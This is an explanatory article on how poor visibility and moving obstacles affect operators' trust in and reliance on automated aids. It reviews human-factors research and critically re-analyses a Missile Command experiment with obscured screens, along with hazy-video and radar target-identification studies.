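# Poor visibility, moving obstacles and reliance on automated aids

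## Why visibility and movement affect the use of an automated aid

An automated aid is a system that advises a person on a task or carries out part of it. Some aids mark suspicious shapes in an image or recommend a route; others steer a car or run a pump while a person watches. The operator, the person who does or supervises the task, can usually accept what the aid offers, correct it or switch it off. Since at least the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies people at work with machines, have studied how operators make that choice.

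Deciding whether to rely on an automated aid is harder when the operator cannot see properly. Fog, haze, darkness, smoke, glare or an obstructed screen can hide or blur what the operator would need to see to check the aid. If a vehicle is moving, it may also be somewhere else by the time the operator decides. Operators might rely on the aid more in these conditions because they have little other information, or less because a mistake seems more dangerous. It isn't obvious which they will do, or which would be right.

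Relying on automation too much or too little can have serious consequences. In *Trust in automation*, a widely used review, Lee and See (2004) describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controllers, and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

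### Reliance, trust and calibration

Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an aid's output or leaving the aid in control. Many researchers call this "dependence", and some reserve "reliance" for the narrower case in which a person takes an alarm's silence to mean that all is well. Reliance differs from trust, which Lee and See define as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person.

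Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that is based on beliefs about the aid and influences the operator's intention to use it or not. The operator then acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Other factors also affect whether the operator uses the aid, including workload, the effort of switching it on, the perceived risk and the operator's confidence in working without it, so reliance can change even when trust does not.

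People who report more trust in an automated aid do not reliably use it more. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged the correlations that earlier studies had reported between people's ratings of trust and their use of an aid. The mean was .15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in use, though individual results ranged from −.23 to .71. A later review by Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low average. Because these correlations compare different people, they leave open whether one person's use rises and falls with that person's own trust.

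Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, tracked 80 online participants as the reliability of an aid changed. Participants judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange squares, in a 51 to 49 mix, then saw the aid's recommendation and could change their answer. The aid improved from 50% to 100% correct over six blocks of trials for half of them, and declined from 100% to 50% for the other half. Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups, but the tendency to switch to the aid's answer drifted upwards in one group and downwards in the other. These trends were slight and neither was significant by itself, but the two groups did differ. If people rely on an aid more when fog comes down, that is therefore poor evidence that they have come to trust it more.

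The two kinds of failure are usually called misuse, which means relying too much on automation, and disuse, which means neglecting or underusing it. The terms come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*. Experimenters tend to define them in ways they can count trial by trial. For example, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, treat misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice.

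That works as a score, but an operator who follows a good aid through thick haze will sometimes accept a wrong answer, and each one counts as misuse even though following the aid was the better bet. A fairer standard judges the decision by what the operator could have expected beforehand, whatever the outcome. Over-reliance then means relying on the aid when the operator's own judgement, or a check, had a better expected result. Under-reliance means rejecting or correcting the aid when following it had a better expected result.

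Calibration is the match between an operator's trust or reliance and what the aid can actually do. Lee and See describe trust as having high "temporal specificity" when it follows the aid's capability from moment to moment, and low specificity when it reflects only the long run. A driver's trust may match a system's average performance over a year almost perfectly and still be far too high on a foggy morning when the system can hardly find the lane. Trust also takes time to adjust, and fog can roll in faster. In the studies that Lee and See review, an aid's fault lowered trust most strongly at once, with a remaining effect spread over the following period, and recovery took time too.

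### Missing evidence and stale evidence

An operator verifies an aid's output by checking it against independent evidence, such as by looking at the road instead of the dashboard display, or at the photograph instead of the box the software has drawn on it. Poor visibility and movement both make verification harder, but in different ways, which affects what the operator can do about it.

Occlusion removes evidence, so an operator who stares for another ten seconds at a doorway hidden by smoke learns little more about it. In haze or darkness, a longer look may still pick out a shape, but each second of looking reveals less than it would in good visibility. The operator needs another source of information, or a thinner patch of haze, more than extra time.

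When a vehicle or obstacle is moving, the driver can still see the evidence, but it goes out of date. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres every second, so it travels about 56 metres while its driver spends two seconds checking a warning. Looking again gives the driver newer information, but that also starts to go out of date, and the time to act may pass before the driver has finished checking.

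Visibility and movement roughly correspond to different parts of situation awareness, which is knowing what is present, what it means and what it will do next. Occlusion makes it harder to know what is present, while movement makes it more important to predict what will happen next. Both problems arise when a moving object passes behind cover and the operator has to guess where it will come out, as players must in a missile-defence game with part of the screen hidden.

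Poor visibility and moving obstacles create environmental uncertainty, which means that information about the surroundings is missing or changing. This is different from uncertainty about how the aid works, since even an engineer who wrote a lane-keeping program can't see through fog. But environmental uncertainty also makes it harder to judge the aid. People learn how good an aid is largely by watching what it does, as Lee and See stress, and an operator who can't see the road can't see the aid's mistakes on it. In fog, operators may therefore keep trusting an aid when they should be checking it more closely.

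### Why reliance might rise

The best-supported reason to expect more reliance is that people tend to use an aid when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves, and to work by hand otherwise. If poor visibility lowers their self-confidence without changing their trust in the aid, they become more likely to use it.

The evidence goes back to experiments in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where people chose between manual and automatic control while faults came and went (Lee, 1992, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*). A statistical model based on trust and self-confidence accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in their use of three automatic controllers. The model also included each person's standing bias for or against automation, so these figures overstate how much trust and self-confidence explain together. According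 to Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, operators in such plant simulations turned even to unreliable automation when they could no longer manage conditions by hand.

A navigation study that Lee and See describe is closer to the problem of not seeing the way ahead, because fog arguably makes a familiar road unfamiliar. When an in-car system gave wrong information, drivers in a familiar city, who had more self-confidence, lost more trust in the system and relied on it less than drivers in an unfamiliar city.

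This account depends on people noticing that they have got worse, which they don't always do. In Patton's first experiment, 155 undergraduates matched package codes while dispatching trucks as the trucks filled. They could choose to have an alert tell them when a truck was ready, and it was correct on 13 trucks out of 15. Those who never chose the alert had far more self-confidence, relative to their trust in it, than those who did, although they gave the ratings after choosing, so some may have fitted the rating to the choice. When Patton made the codes harder to tell apart, correct matching fell from 93% to 81% and correct dispatching from 63% to 57%. Self-confidence about the trucks barely changed, from 6.55 to 6.33 on a ten-point scale, and the number of people choosing the alert did not change significantly.

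The alert did not help with the codes, which may be why making them harder did not lower participants' confidence about the trucks. In a second experiment, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the aid did differ between the easiest level and the hardest. In a third, participants' perceived workload influenced their use of the aid. The self-confidence account probably applies only when the loss of visibility is obvious to the person, as in thick fog but perhaps not in a slow loss of contrast at dusk.

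Reliance might also rise simply because checking takes more effort. Gegoff and colleagues draw on models in which people attend to information according to its expected value and the effort needed to get it. Some theorists conclude from such models that checking a highly reliable aid less often is adaptive. In fog, each check takes more effort and provides less information, so an operator may check less often without any change in their opinion of the aid.

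### Why reliance might fall

Danger tends to make people less willing to rely on an automated aid. *Trust Us*, a paper that sets out a simple model of trust in AI, describes people as weighing their trust in a system against the risk they perceive before they form an intention to rely on it. A driver may trust a lane-keeping system as much in fog as in sunshine and still take the wheel, because an error in fog would be harder to recover from.

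A general sense of danger in fog does not by itself favour either the aid or manual control, because fog makes manual driving more dangerous too. It favours manual control only if the driver believes that the aid's errors would be worse than his or her own, or would come with less warning.

A better reason to rely less on an aid in poor visibility is that the aid may also perform worse. Lee and See point out that weather can degrade an aid's performance and make reliance inappropriate. Shared degradation occurs when one condition impairs both the operator's sight and the aid's sensors. For example, glare, fog and dust can affect both a driver's sight and the cameras used by Tesla's driver assistance. Fog does not affect a route planner that uses a stored map, and it may have little effect on an aid with a different kind of sensor. The same haze can therefore be a reason to follow one aid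 and overrule another, and an operator cannot tell which applies without knowing how the haze affects the aid.

Movement adds time pressure, which can also either raise or lower reliance. Lee and See note that operators may trust an aid and intend to use it but not have time to engage it. Much depends on what happens if the operator does nothing. An operator who is short of time leaves the aid in control if it is already running, but carries on by hand if they have to switch it on first. This difference alone could lead two experiments with equally fast targets to find opposite effects on reliance.

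### When following the aid is the better bet

Suppose an operator and an automated aid each judge whether a vehicle in an image is friendly or hostile. The two answers are equally likely beforehand, and the operator's errors are independent of the aid's. The operator has to choose between the two judgments only when they disagree.

Log-odds are a convenient measure of how much each opinion should count. For an accuracy of *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero for a coin toss and increases with accuracy. If two opinions are independent, their log-odds add when they agree and subtract when they conflict, so the opinion with the larger log-odds prevails in a conflict.

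In clear view, the operator is right 90% of the time (a log-odds weight of 2.20) and the aid 80% of the time (1.39), so the operator should overrule the aid when they disagree. If haze cuts the operator's accuracy to 65% (0.62) but doesn't affect the aid, the operator should follow the aid. If the haze also cuts the aid's accuracy to 60% (0.41), neither is very accurate, but the operator should go back to overruling the aid.

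| Conditions | Operator alone | Aid alone | Disagreements per 100 cases | Operator right | Aid right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 90% (2.20) | 80% (1.39) | 26 | 18 | 8 | Overrule |
| Haze impairs the operator only | 65% (0.62) | 80% (1.39) | 41 | 13 | 28 | Follow |
| Haze impairs both | 65% (0.62) | 60% (0.41) | 47 | 26 | 21 | Overrule |

When conditions change from those in the top row to those in the middle row, an operator who starts deferring to the aid is right to do so, which shows that greater reliance is not always over-reliance. An operator who keeps overruling the aid in the middle row, out of habit or pride, gets 65 of every 100 cases right instead of a possible 80. An observer who watched only for excessive trust would miss this under-reliance.

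The example also shows why it is risky to look for one level of reliability below which an aid becomes useless. Balfe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put this level at about 70%. Lee and See, who collected estimates of the point where trust falls sharply, found figures from 60% to 90% and concluded that no single level was adequate. An aid that is right 70% of the time offers little to an operator who is right 90% of the time, but a fair amount to one whose accuracy has fallen to 65% in haze. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, accordingly predict use from the difference between the aid's reliability and that of manual operation.

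The 65% in the table is an average, and haze is patchy. An operator who sees one vehicle clearly, and is right 95% of the time with such views, has log-odds of 2.94 on that vehicle and should overrule the aid there while deferring to it elsewhere. One kind of error may also do more harm than the other. In the middle row the odds favour the aid by 28 to 13, so the operator should still overrule it if wrongly following it would do more than about 2.2 times the harm of wrongly overruling it.

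The operator's and the aid's errors may not be independent either, especially when the same haze obscures both views. Whichever is more accurate overall is still right in more of their disagreements, however much their errors overlap. But overlap makes their agreement less reliable, so an operator who took comfort from it would be too confident that they were both right. In the bottom row, the two are right in about 74% of the cases where they agree if their errors are independent. If their errors overlapped as far as those accuracies allow, that would drop to 63%.

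The largest difficulty is that operators don't have the table, so they have to estimate both accuracies, in conditions they may seldom have met and often without anyone telling them afterwards who was right. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* describes three errors: failing to recognise that there is a choice between automated and manual work, misjudging the value of either option, and knowingly picking the worse one. Poor visibility seems most likely to cause misjudgement. An operator who still uses clear-weather estimates in haze will overrule the aid in the middle row, even though the aid is more accurate there. One who adjusts only the estimate of their own ability will follow the aid in the bottom row, even though it is less accurate than they are.

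### More uncaught errors with no change in attitude

In the table, the operator provides a second opinion. In many jobs, though, the operator is closer to an inspector who tries to catch mistakes in what the aid does or proposes. Poor visibility can make those mistakes harder to catch, even if the operator's attitude toward the aid doesn't change.

Suppose an aid errs on 20% of cases and the operator inspects every case. In clear view, the operator catches 90% of the errors, so 2% of all cases end in an uncaught error. In fog, the operator catches only 40% of the errors, and uncaught errors rise sixfold to 12% of cases, even though the operator looks just as hard and trusts the aid no more than before. If the fog also doubled the aid's error rate to 40%, uncaught errors would reach 24% of cases.

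If the operator never rejects a correct output, an experimenter who counts acceptances will see them rise from 82% of cases in clear view to 92% in fog. This is growing reliance in the behavioural sense, and a researcher could easily write it up as complacency. But advice to trust the aid less would do little for an operator who is already looking as hard as possible. It might help if it led the operator to slow down, stop or get evidence from somewhere else.

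### Diagnosing over-reliance

To show that poor visibility causes over-reliance, and not merely more reliance, a researcher needs to know how well the operator would have done alone in the same conditions. If the baseline is performance in clear view, any deference to the aid in haze will look like over-reliance. Holland and colleagues measured unaided performance on every trial by asking for an answer before showing the recommendation. They acknowledge that committing to an answer first may change how people regard the advice that follows.

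The researcher also needs to measure the aid's accuracy alone in the same conditions, because an overall figure from a manual or a fair-weather trial does not show when conditions impair both the operator and the aid. The researcher can then compare each baseline with the performance of operator and aid together. Patton notes that people often bring the joint result below what the aid would have achieved alone, which points to under-reliance. A joint result worse than the operator's own baseline suggests that the aid has misled the operator.

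Researchers need to compare what the operator does when the aid is wrong with what the operator does when it is right, because the overall acceptance rate does not separate the two. For example, two operators might each accept 80 of 100 recommendations from an aid that is right 80 times. One accepts all the correct recommendations and rejects all the wrong ones. The other accepts 64 correct and 16 wrong, as would happen if the operator rejected every fifth recommendation without looking. If there are only two possible answers, the first operator gets 100 right and the second gets 68.

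## A missile-defence game with part of the screen hidden

Fog on a real road changes the driver's view, the camera's view and the danger together, but a video game can change the player's view alone. Daronnat (2021), in *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*, hid parts of the screen from 96 players while an aid that helped them aim worked as before. The players could lose only cities in the game, so fear of an accident can't have made them more cautious about the aid.

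Daronnat concluded that near-total darkness made players complacent, meaning they trusted the aid more, relied on it more and hit fewer missiles. Hiding only the top half of the screen seemed instead to keep players engaged and improve their results. There is reasonable evidence that darkness raised trust, but much less that it caused complacency, mainly because nobody played in the dark without the aid.

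### How the player and the aid share the crosshair

The game is a version of *Missile Command*, an arcade game from 1980. Missiles fall from the top of the screen towards four cities at the bottom, and the player tries to destroy them with projectiles from a gun turret. Each projectile flies to the point where the crosshair was when the player fired, explodes there and destroys any missile within a small circle. The flight takes time, so the player has to aim ahead of the missile.

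The aid steers the crosshair. It ranks the missiles by how close they are to the crosshair and to the cities, picks one, and uses that missile's position and speed to calculate where a projectile would meet it. Daronnat added a random error to each aim, so players could not learn a fixed correction, such as always nudging the crosshair to the left. This may have reduced their trust in the aid. *Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier laboratory study with 30 players, found that players trusted a reliable aid more when its errors were easy to predict.

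Only the player can fire. The player can also take over the crosshair at any time with the arrow keys, and it moves at the same speed whether the player or the aid steers. When the aid aims the crosshair, the player can accept the aim by firing, steer elsewhere, or hold fire. Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022) later gave 180 players on-screen explanations alongside the aid.

Daronnat measured reliance by counting the seconds that the player spent steering in each round, with more steering taken to mean less reliance. Players without an aid steered for an average of 34.5 seconds in a 90-second round, even though nobody else could move the crosshair, so the measure evidently counts time spent moving the crosshair rather than time in control of it. With the aid and a clear screen, players steered for 24.0 seconds. That is about 70% of the time they spent steering without an aid, so they were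 far from leaving all the aiming to the aid.

Steering time is a sensible measure, but it does not increase when a player distrusts an aim and holds fire. It also counts a correction that turns a miss into a hit the same as one that spoils a good aim. Poor visibility makes it harder to interpret, because steering time may fall only because players notice fewer of the aid's errors, or rise because they are moving the crosshair to look around.

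### Four ways to hide the screen

Daronnat recruited players online in the UK, aged 21 to 31, and they used their own computers. Each played two sessions with a clear screen, first with the aid and then without it, followed by four sessions with the aid and an obstruction. The order of those four varied between players. Every session had an easier and a harder round, and in the last four sessions the obstruction was on screen for half of each round.

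In one session, static hid the top half of the screen, so players saw missiles only once they were halfway to the cities. At the fastest setting, a missile would take about five seconds to fall the height of a 720-pixel screen, the lowest resolution the experiment accepted, and would be visible for only the last two and a half. In another session, static hid the bottom half, so players could see missiles appear but then had to remember them and work out where they were.

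A third obstruction was a pair of clouds that drifted from left to right, one across the top of the screen and one across the bottom. Together they always hid half the screen, but any hidden area came back into view if the player waited. The last obstruction was darkness, which covered everything except a small area around the crosshair.

In darkness, the player can see only the lit area, which moves with the crosshair when the aid steers it to a missile. To look elsewhere and check the aid's choice of target, the player has to take over the crosshair, which means giving up the aid's aim and probably losing sight of the missile it had found. With a clear screen, the player can check by glancing at the other missiles while the aid keeps steering.

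Daronnat calls this tunnel vision, a term from research on people with a narrowed field of view, who must scan more to gather the same information. It makes the player's behaviour harder to interpret, because someone who leaves the aid in control in the dark may think it aims well, or may just want to keep the light on a missile.

Tunnel vision could also make the aid look better than it is. In clear view, players can see the missiles the aid ignores. In darkness, those missiles fall unseen, while the ones it finds appear next to the crosshair. The game showed a count of hits and misses at the end of each session, but players couldn't tell from the totals whether the misses were the aid's fault.

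### What changed when players could see less

Obstructions did not lower trust in the aid, although Daronnat had expected them to. The table gives the averages for each session. Players rated their trust by how far they agreed with the statement "I can trust the agent", from 1 (complete distrust) to 7 (total trust). They also rated their own success in a standard workload questionnaire.

| Session | Share of missiles hit | Hits per shot | Seconds of manual control | Trust in the aid | Self-rated success |
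|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, without the aid | 0.75 | 0.65 | 34.5 | – | 39.7 |
| Clear, with the aid | 0.77 | 0.57 | 24.0 | 3.49 | 43.0 |
| Moving clouds, with the aid | 0.74 | 0.50 | 23.7 | 3.83 | 38.8 |
| Darkness, with the aid | 0.72 | 0.56 | 22.5 | 4.11 | 35.8 |
| Top half hidden, with the aid | 0.79 | 0.57 | 25.1 | 3.90 | 43.7 |
| Bottom half hidden, with the aid | 0.72 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 3.64 | 36.5 |

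Players trusted the aid more under every obstruction than with a clear screen, though never strongly. Trust was highest in darkness, the only session in which the average passed 4, the middle of the scale.

Steering time changed much less. It fell by 1.5 seconds in darkness and 1.7 seconds with the bottom half hidden, barely changed with the clouds, and rose by 1.1 seconds with the top half hidden. On these averages, players corrected the aid for slightly longer when the top half was hidden and no longer under the other obstructions, although Daronnat writes that they did so for much longer under any kind of obstruction. Players also steered for about as long with the bottom half hidden as in darkness, which does not fit Daronnat's conclusion that they relied on the aid more in darkness than when either half of the screen was hidden.

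Players hit the same share of missiles in darkness as they did with the bottom half of the screen hidden, and steered for almost the same time. Yet they trusted the aid more in darkness than in any other session, while trust with the bottom half hidden was the lowest of the four obstructions. If trust drove reliance, steering time should have differed too. Over all players and sessions, people who trusted the aid more did steer less, with a correlation of −0.31. That is stronger than the average of 0.15 that Patton found between trust and use in earlier studies, but it still accounts for less than a tenth of the variation.

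All these averages understate the effect of the obstructions, because the screen was clear for half of every round. If players behaved in the clear half just as they had in the clear session, then in the obstructed half they would have steered for 10.5 seconds instead of 12.0, about 12% less, and hit about 67% of the missiles instead of 77%. The effect on steering is still modest, but the effect on hits no longer looks so small.

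### How firm the differences are

The best-supported result is that players hit more missiles with the top half of the screen hidden than under any other obstruction. The test statistics Daronnat reports for those three comparisons are large enough to rule out chance as a serious explanation. The order of the obstructed sessions varied between players, so practice can't explain the result either.

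The difference in trust between darkness and the hidden bottom half is also probably real, though small. A randomly chosen rating from the darkness session would be higher than one from the other session about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This is the only significant difference in trust that Daronnat reports between two sessions, although the discussion section describes trust in darkness as significantly higher than under any other obstruction.

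The evidence on reliance is weaker than reported. Daronnat reports that players steered significantly longer with the top half hidden than in darkness or with the bottom half hidden, and gives a p-value below 0.0001 for both comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if chance alone were at work. But with 96 players, the reported t statistics of 2.73 and 2.38 correspond to p-values of about 0.008 and 0.02.

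Those would still pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if they were the only comparisons. But four obstructions make six possible pairs, and testing more pairs makes it more likely that one will differ by chance. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction, which Daronnat sets out to apply throughout the thesis, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, the difference between the hidden top half and darkness only just passes, at about 0.045, and the difference between the two hidden halves fails, at about 0.12. Including the two clear sessions makes 15 pairs, and neither difference passes.

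Other figures have similar problems. Daronnat gives an F statistic of 0.77, again with a p-value below 0.0001, for the effect of task complexity on a score that combines the share of missiles hit with the hits per shot. An F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation expected by chance, so a value below 1 can't be significant. These may be reporting errors, and they don't cast doubt on the averages. But the claim that the type of obstruction changed reliance depends on differences of less than three seconds and on p-values that need recalculating.

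### What players knew, and what they said

Daronnat measured situation awareness by freezing the game partway through, hiding the screen and asking players how many missiles had been in the top and bottom halves. The score was the player's guess minus the true number, so a perfect score was zero.

Players tended to guess more accurately with the aid than without it, perhaps because they had more attention to spare. Their guesses varied most in darkness, but the difference between darkness and clouds was not statistically significant. Players underestimated the number of missiles in the bottom half of the screen more when that half was hidden than when the top half was. They could plausibly have forgotten about missiles they couldn't see, but this difference would also miss the 0.05 threshold after correcting for six comparisons.

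Counting missiles is also a limited test because it doesn't measure whether players can predict the missiles' positions, which is the skill Daronnat designed this obstruction to require. With the bottom half of the screen hidden, a player might know that three missiles are there and still have no idea where to aim.

After the last session, Daronnat asked players how each obstruction had affected their ability to play and their reliance on the aid. Three researchers then labelled the answers. For darkness, they marked increased reliance 213 times and decreased reliance 27 times. The gap was smaller for the hidden bottom half (147 to 39) and the clouds (153 to 62), and smallest for the hidden top half (108 to 72). These are counts of labels, not people, as there were more labels than players. The researchers agreed only moderately about increased reliance, and much less about decreased reliance.

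Players therefore said that darkness greatly changed their reliance on the aid, but their steering time hardly changed. The question may have encouraged this answer, since it asked how the obstruction had affected their reliance, not whether it had. But players may also have meant something that steering time doesn't measure. With a clear screen, a player might look over all the missiles, agree with the aid's choice and fire. In darkness, the same player might see one missile, have nothing to compare it with, and fire. Steering time is zero in both cases, although the player depends on the aid far more in the second.

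Players' ratings of their own success suggest that they had a fair idea of how well they were doing. If higher numbers mean more success, as the question's wording implies, the ratings follow the share of missiles hit almost exactly across all six sessions. Players felt least successful in darkness and most successful with the top half of the screen hidden.

Ranking the five sessions with the aid by steering time gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how successful players felt, with more steering in the sessions that felt more successful. This is roughly what we would expect if people rely on an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. In darkness, players trusted the aid more, felt they were doing badly, and steered a little less. This evidence is only suggestive, because players were rating their joint performance with the aid afterwards, not how well they could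 have managed alone.

### Complacency, or a sensible response to the dark

In the dark, players could have ignored the aid and swept the lit area across the screen to look for missiles. Instead, they largely accepted what the aid showed them, and they hit fewer missiles than when the top half of the screen was hidden. Daronnat argues that this shows how easily complacency sets in when an obstruction hides crucial information, even though the aid is no better than before.

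This was over-reliance only if the players would have hit more missiles in darkness without the aid, and the experiment had no session that tested this. Players without the aid hit 75% of missiles when they could see the whole screen. With the aid, they hit 72% in the rounds that were dark half the time. For them to have done better by abandoning the aid, losing sight of nearly everything for half of each round must have lowered an unaided player's hit rate by less than three percentage points, which is hard to believe.

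The aid's own hit rate also suggests that players mostly followed it in the dark, since they would then be expected to do about as well as the aid. Daronnat describes the aid as 80% accurate, but tuned it in simulations, with no human player, to hit about 70% of missiles. Players seem to have hit a similar share, 67%, during the dark half of each round, though that estimate could easily be off by several points. The 70% is also only a rough baseline, because the aid never fired in the real game and a person may choose different moments to shoot.

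A weaker version of the complacency argument is still possible. Players could have scanned briefly between shots and then handed control back to the aid, which might have saved a few more cities. An experimenter could test this by instructing some players to scan and leaving others to play as they liked. If those who scanned hit more missiles, the others were relying on the aid too much. Diagnosing over-reliance requires three comparisons, and Daronnat's experiment offers only an approximate version of one, the comparison with the aid alone.

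Complacency is also an odd description of the players in darkness, who gave themselves the lowest marks for success of any session. Daronnat quotes a definition by Moray and colleagues, in which complacency is a self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance and rests on an unjustified assumption that all is well. These players may well have been less vigilant, but they don't seem to have been satisfied with their performance.

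### Why hiding the top half did so little harm

Daronnat had predicted that players would trust and rely on the aid more when an obstruction forced them to react quickly. Hiding the top half of the screen left players the least time to react, yet they steered slightly more and hit the largest share of missiles. Daronnat suggests that the time pressure kept them focused and counteracted complacency.

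Which half of the screen players could still see may matter more. A missile in the lower half is close to a city, so it is usually the most urgent target. It is also closer to the gun turret, so the projectile reaches it sooner and the player has less to predict. Players can see these missiles when the top half is hidden but not when the bottom half is. If seeing a target worth aiming at makes players both steer more and hit more, steering time and hits will rise together without any change in alertness.

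The extra steering may have an even more mundane explanation. The aid could detect missiles behind the static, so it may sometimes have moved the crosshair into the hidden area, where the player could not judge the aim. Pulling the crosshair back down to a visible missile would add to the steering time. The player would then be choosing a different target from the aid's, which would be reasonable if the visible missile was about to hit a city. A record of where the crosshair was each time a player took over would show how often this happened.

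Daronnat also concludes that players did significantly better with the top half hidden than with a clear screen. The averages are close, at 79% and 77%, and none of the reported comparisons between pairs of sessions tests this difference. Everyone also played two full sessions with a clear screen before any with an obstruction, so practice alone could explain the two-point difference.

The fixed order affects every comparison with the clear screen, including the one for trust. Players gave their first ratings when they had only just started using the aid. They then played a session without it, which may have shown them how useful it was. Either experience could have raised trust in all four later sessions, whatever was on the screen. Practice may also have hidden some of the harm the obstructions did to players' aim. Daronnat could have separated these effects by mixing the clear sessions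 in among the others, or by ending with a second clear session.

### What the moving clouds show about movement

The clouds were the only obstruction that drifted across the screen by itself, but they do not isolate the effect of movement because they also differed from the static obstructions in other ways. They covered parts of both halves of the screen instead of the whole of one, and they uncovered each patch again after a while. A player facing the clouds could therefore wait for a better view, although the missile would fall further in the meantime. Waiting did not help when the bottom half was hidden, because the missile stayed behind the static all the way down.

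The clouds hid some of each half of the screen, so comparing them with the average of the two hidden halves roughly allows for the difference in position. On that basis, movement hardly seems to matter. Players steered for 23.7 seconds in both cases. Trust was 3.83 with the clouds and averaged 3.77 with the hidden halves, and players hit 74% of missiles with the clouds and an average of about 76% with the hidden halves.

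The only larger gap is in hits per shot, which was 0.50 with the clouds against an average of 0.54. Players may have wasted more shots on missiles that had gone behind a cloud. This gap is weak evidence, because hiding parts of both halves may not have an effect midway between hiding one and hiding the other. A fairer test would compare drifting clouds with the same clouds fixed in place.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the missiles' speed. Daronnat divided the players into two groups, one with a more complex task than the other. According to the settings listed in the thesis, the group with the simpler task faced one missile at a time, at 60 pixels a second in the easier round and 140 in the harder one. The other group faced three at a time, at 30 or 50 pixels a second in the easier round and 60 or 80 in the harder one. Daronnat describes this second group as facing more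 and faster missiles, but its missiles were slower in both rounds. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the number of missiles, their speed or both. To learn whether faster targets change reliance, an experimenter would have to vary only the missiles' speed and keep their number the same.

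## Target identification through haze, poor images and dimmed vision

Nobody in Daronnat's missile game played in the dark without the aid, so the results can't show whether players were right to rely on it there. Experiments on target identification come closer. Participants decide whether a scene contains an enemy, a friendly soldier or someone planting a bomb, while an automated aid gives its own answer. Experimenters make the scene harder to see, and some also have people do the task without the aid.

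People relied more on an automated aid when they watched hazy video, viewed noisy radar images or wore dark goggles. Soldiers wearing the goggles said they relied on the aid most in the dimmest light, which is also when it prevented the most mistakes. People viewing the radar images used the aid too little, although the experimenter concluded that they often followed it too much. The effect of relying on the aid in hazy video is harder to judge.

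### Handing hazy clips to an automated analyst

In 2020, a researcher at Old Dominion University in Virginia showed 48 undergraduates video clips, some hazy, and asked them to spot people planting explosives. The students had help from an automated analyst, which the researcher said had been right 78% of the time. For each clip, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to the analyst.

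Students were less accurate in haze and 2.24 times as likely to hand over a decision. That figure is probably an odds ratio, because researchers usually analyse yes-or-no choices with logistic regression, which produces odds ratios. If so, a student who handed over 20% of clear clips, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, would have odds of 0.56 in haze and hand over about 36% of hazy clips. If 2.24 were a ratio of probabilities, the student would hand over about 45%.

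Researchers call this behaviour task shedding. Lehman (2019) had already studied it at the same university in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*. Handing a decision to an aid is a clearer sign of reliance than agreeing with it, because someone who agrees might have reached the same answer alone.

But task shedding does not show how much the aid influences the decisions people still make themselves. People may also hand over a clip because it is tedious or confusing, whatever they think of the aid. The task, which the researcher made complex to resemble real surveillance work, confused some students.

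This may be why students' trust in the analyst predicted their accuracy but not whether they handed over a decision. The result also fits the weak link between trust and use that Patton found across earlier studies. With only 48 students, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link.

The students chose clip by clip whether to rely on the analyst, and some clips are easier to see than others, so comparing their own accuracy in haze with the analyst's 78% would not settle whether they relied on it too much.

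Suppose a student is right about 95% of the clips they can see well and 55% of those they can't. In clear video, 20% of the clips are hard to see, and haze raises this to 36%. Working alone, the student would be right about 87% of the clips in clear video and 81% in haze, beating the analyst in both cases. Handing only the hard clips to the analyst would raise these totals to 92% and 89%.

This student hands over more clips in haze than in clear video and is still less accurate in haze, as the researcher found, but every handover is the right choice. The same pattern could also come from students who gave up on hazy clips they could have judged well. An experimenter could tell these cases apart by asking for a provisional answer to each clip before offering the option to hand it over. Handing over would be a mistake on any group of clips where the provisional answers were right more often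 than the analyst's.

The calculation assumes that the analyst is also right 78% of the time on hard, hazy clips. If haze also impairs the analyst, its accuracy may be lowest on the clips that people most want to hand over to it.

### Radar images and an aid that states its confidence

In an earlier experiment at Old Dominion, reported in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009), undergraduates searched simulated radar images for enemy soldiers and vehicles. After removing nine people who always gave the same answer, Spain had results from 80 students who used an aid and 26 who did not.

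Each image appeared for one second. Enemy targets faced left and friendly ones faced right, and about half of the images contained an enemy. Students said whether they thought an enemy was present, then immediately learned whether they were right. They gained a point for a correct answer and lost one for a mistake. Each student judged 96 images with moderate noise and 96 with heavy noise, which made the targets much harder to see.

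Whenever the aid gave advice, it displayed a message that a target could be present, with a confidence of 75%, 50% or 25%. At each level, that percentage of the images did contain a target. The aid gave no advice on another quarter of the images. All the students with the aid used the same one, but half read that it was an "expert" system already in military use, and half read that it was a "novice" system with a limited database.

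When this aid gives a confidence of 25% that a target is present, there is probably no target, so 25% is as informative as 75%. A confidence of 50% doesn't help at all. Someone who can see nothing in the image should answer yes at 75% and no at 25%.

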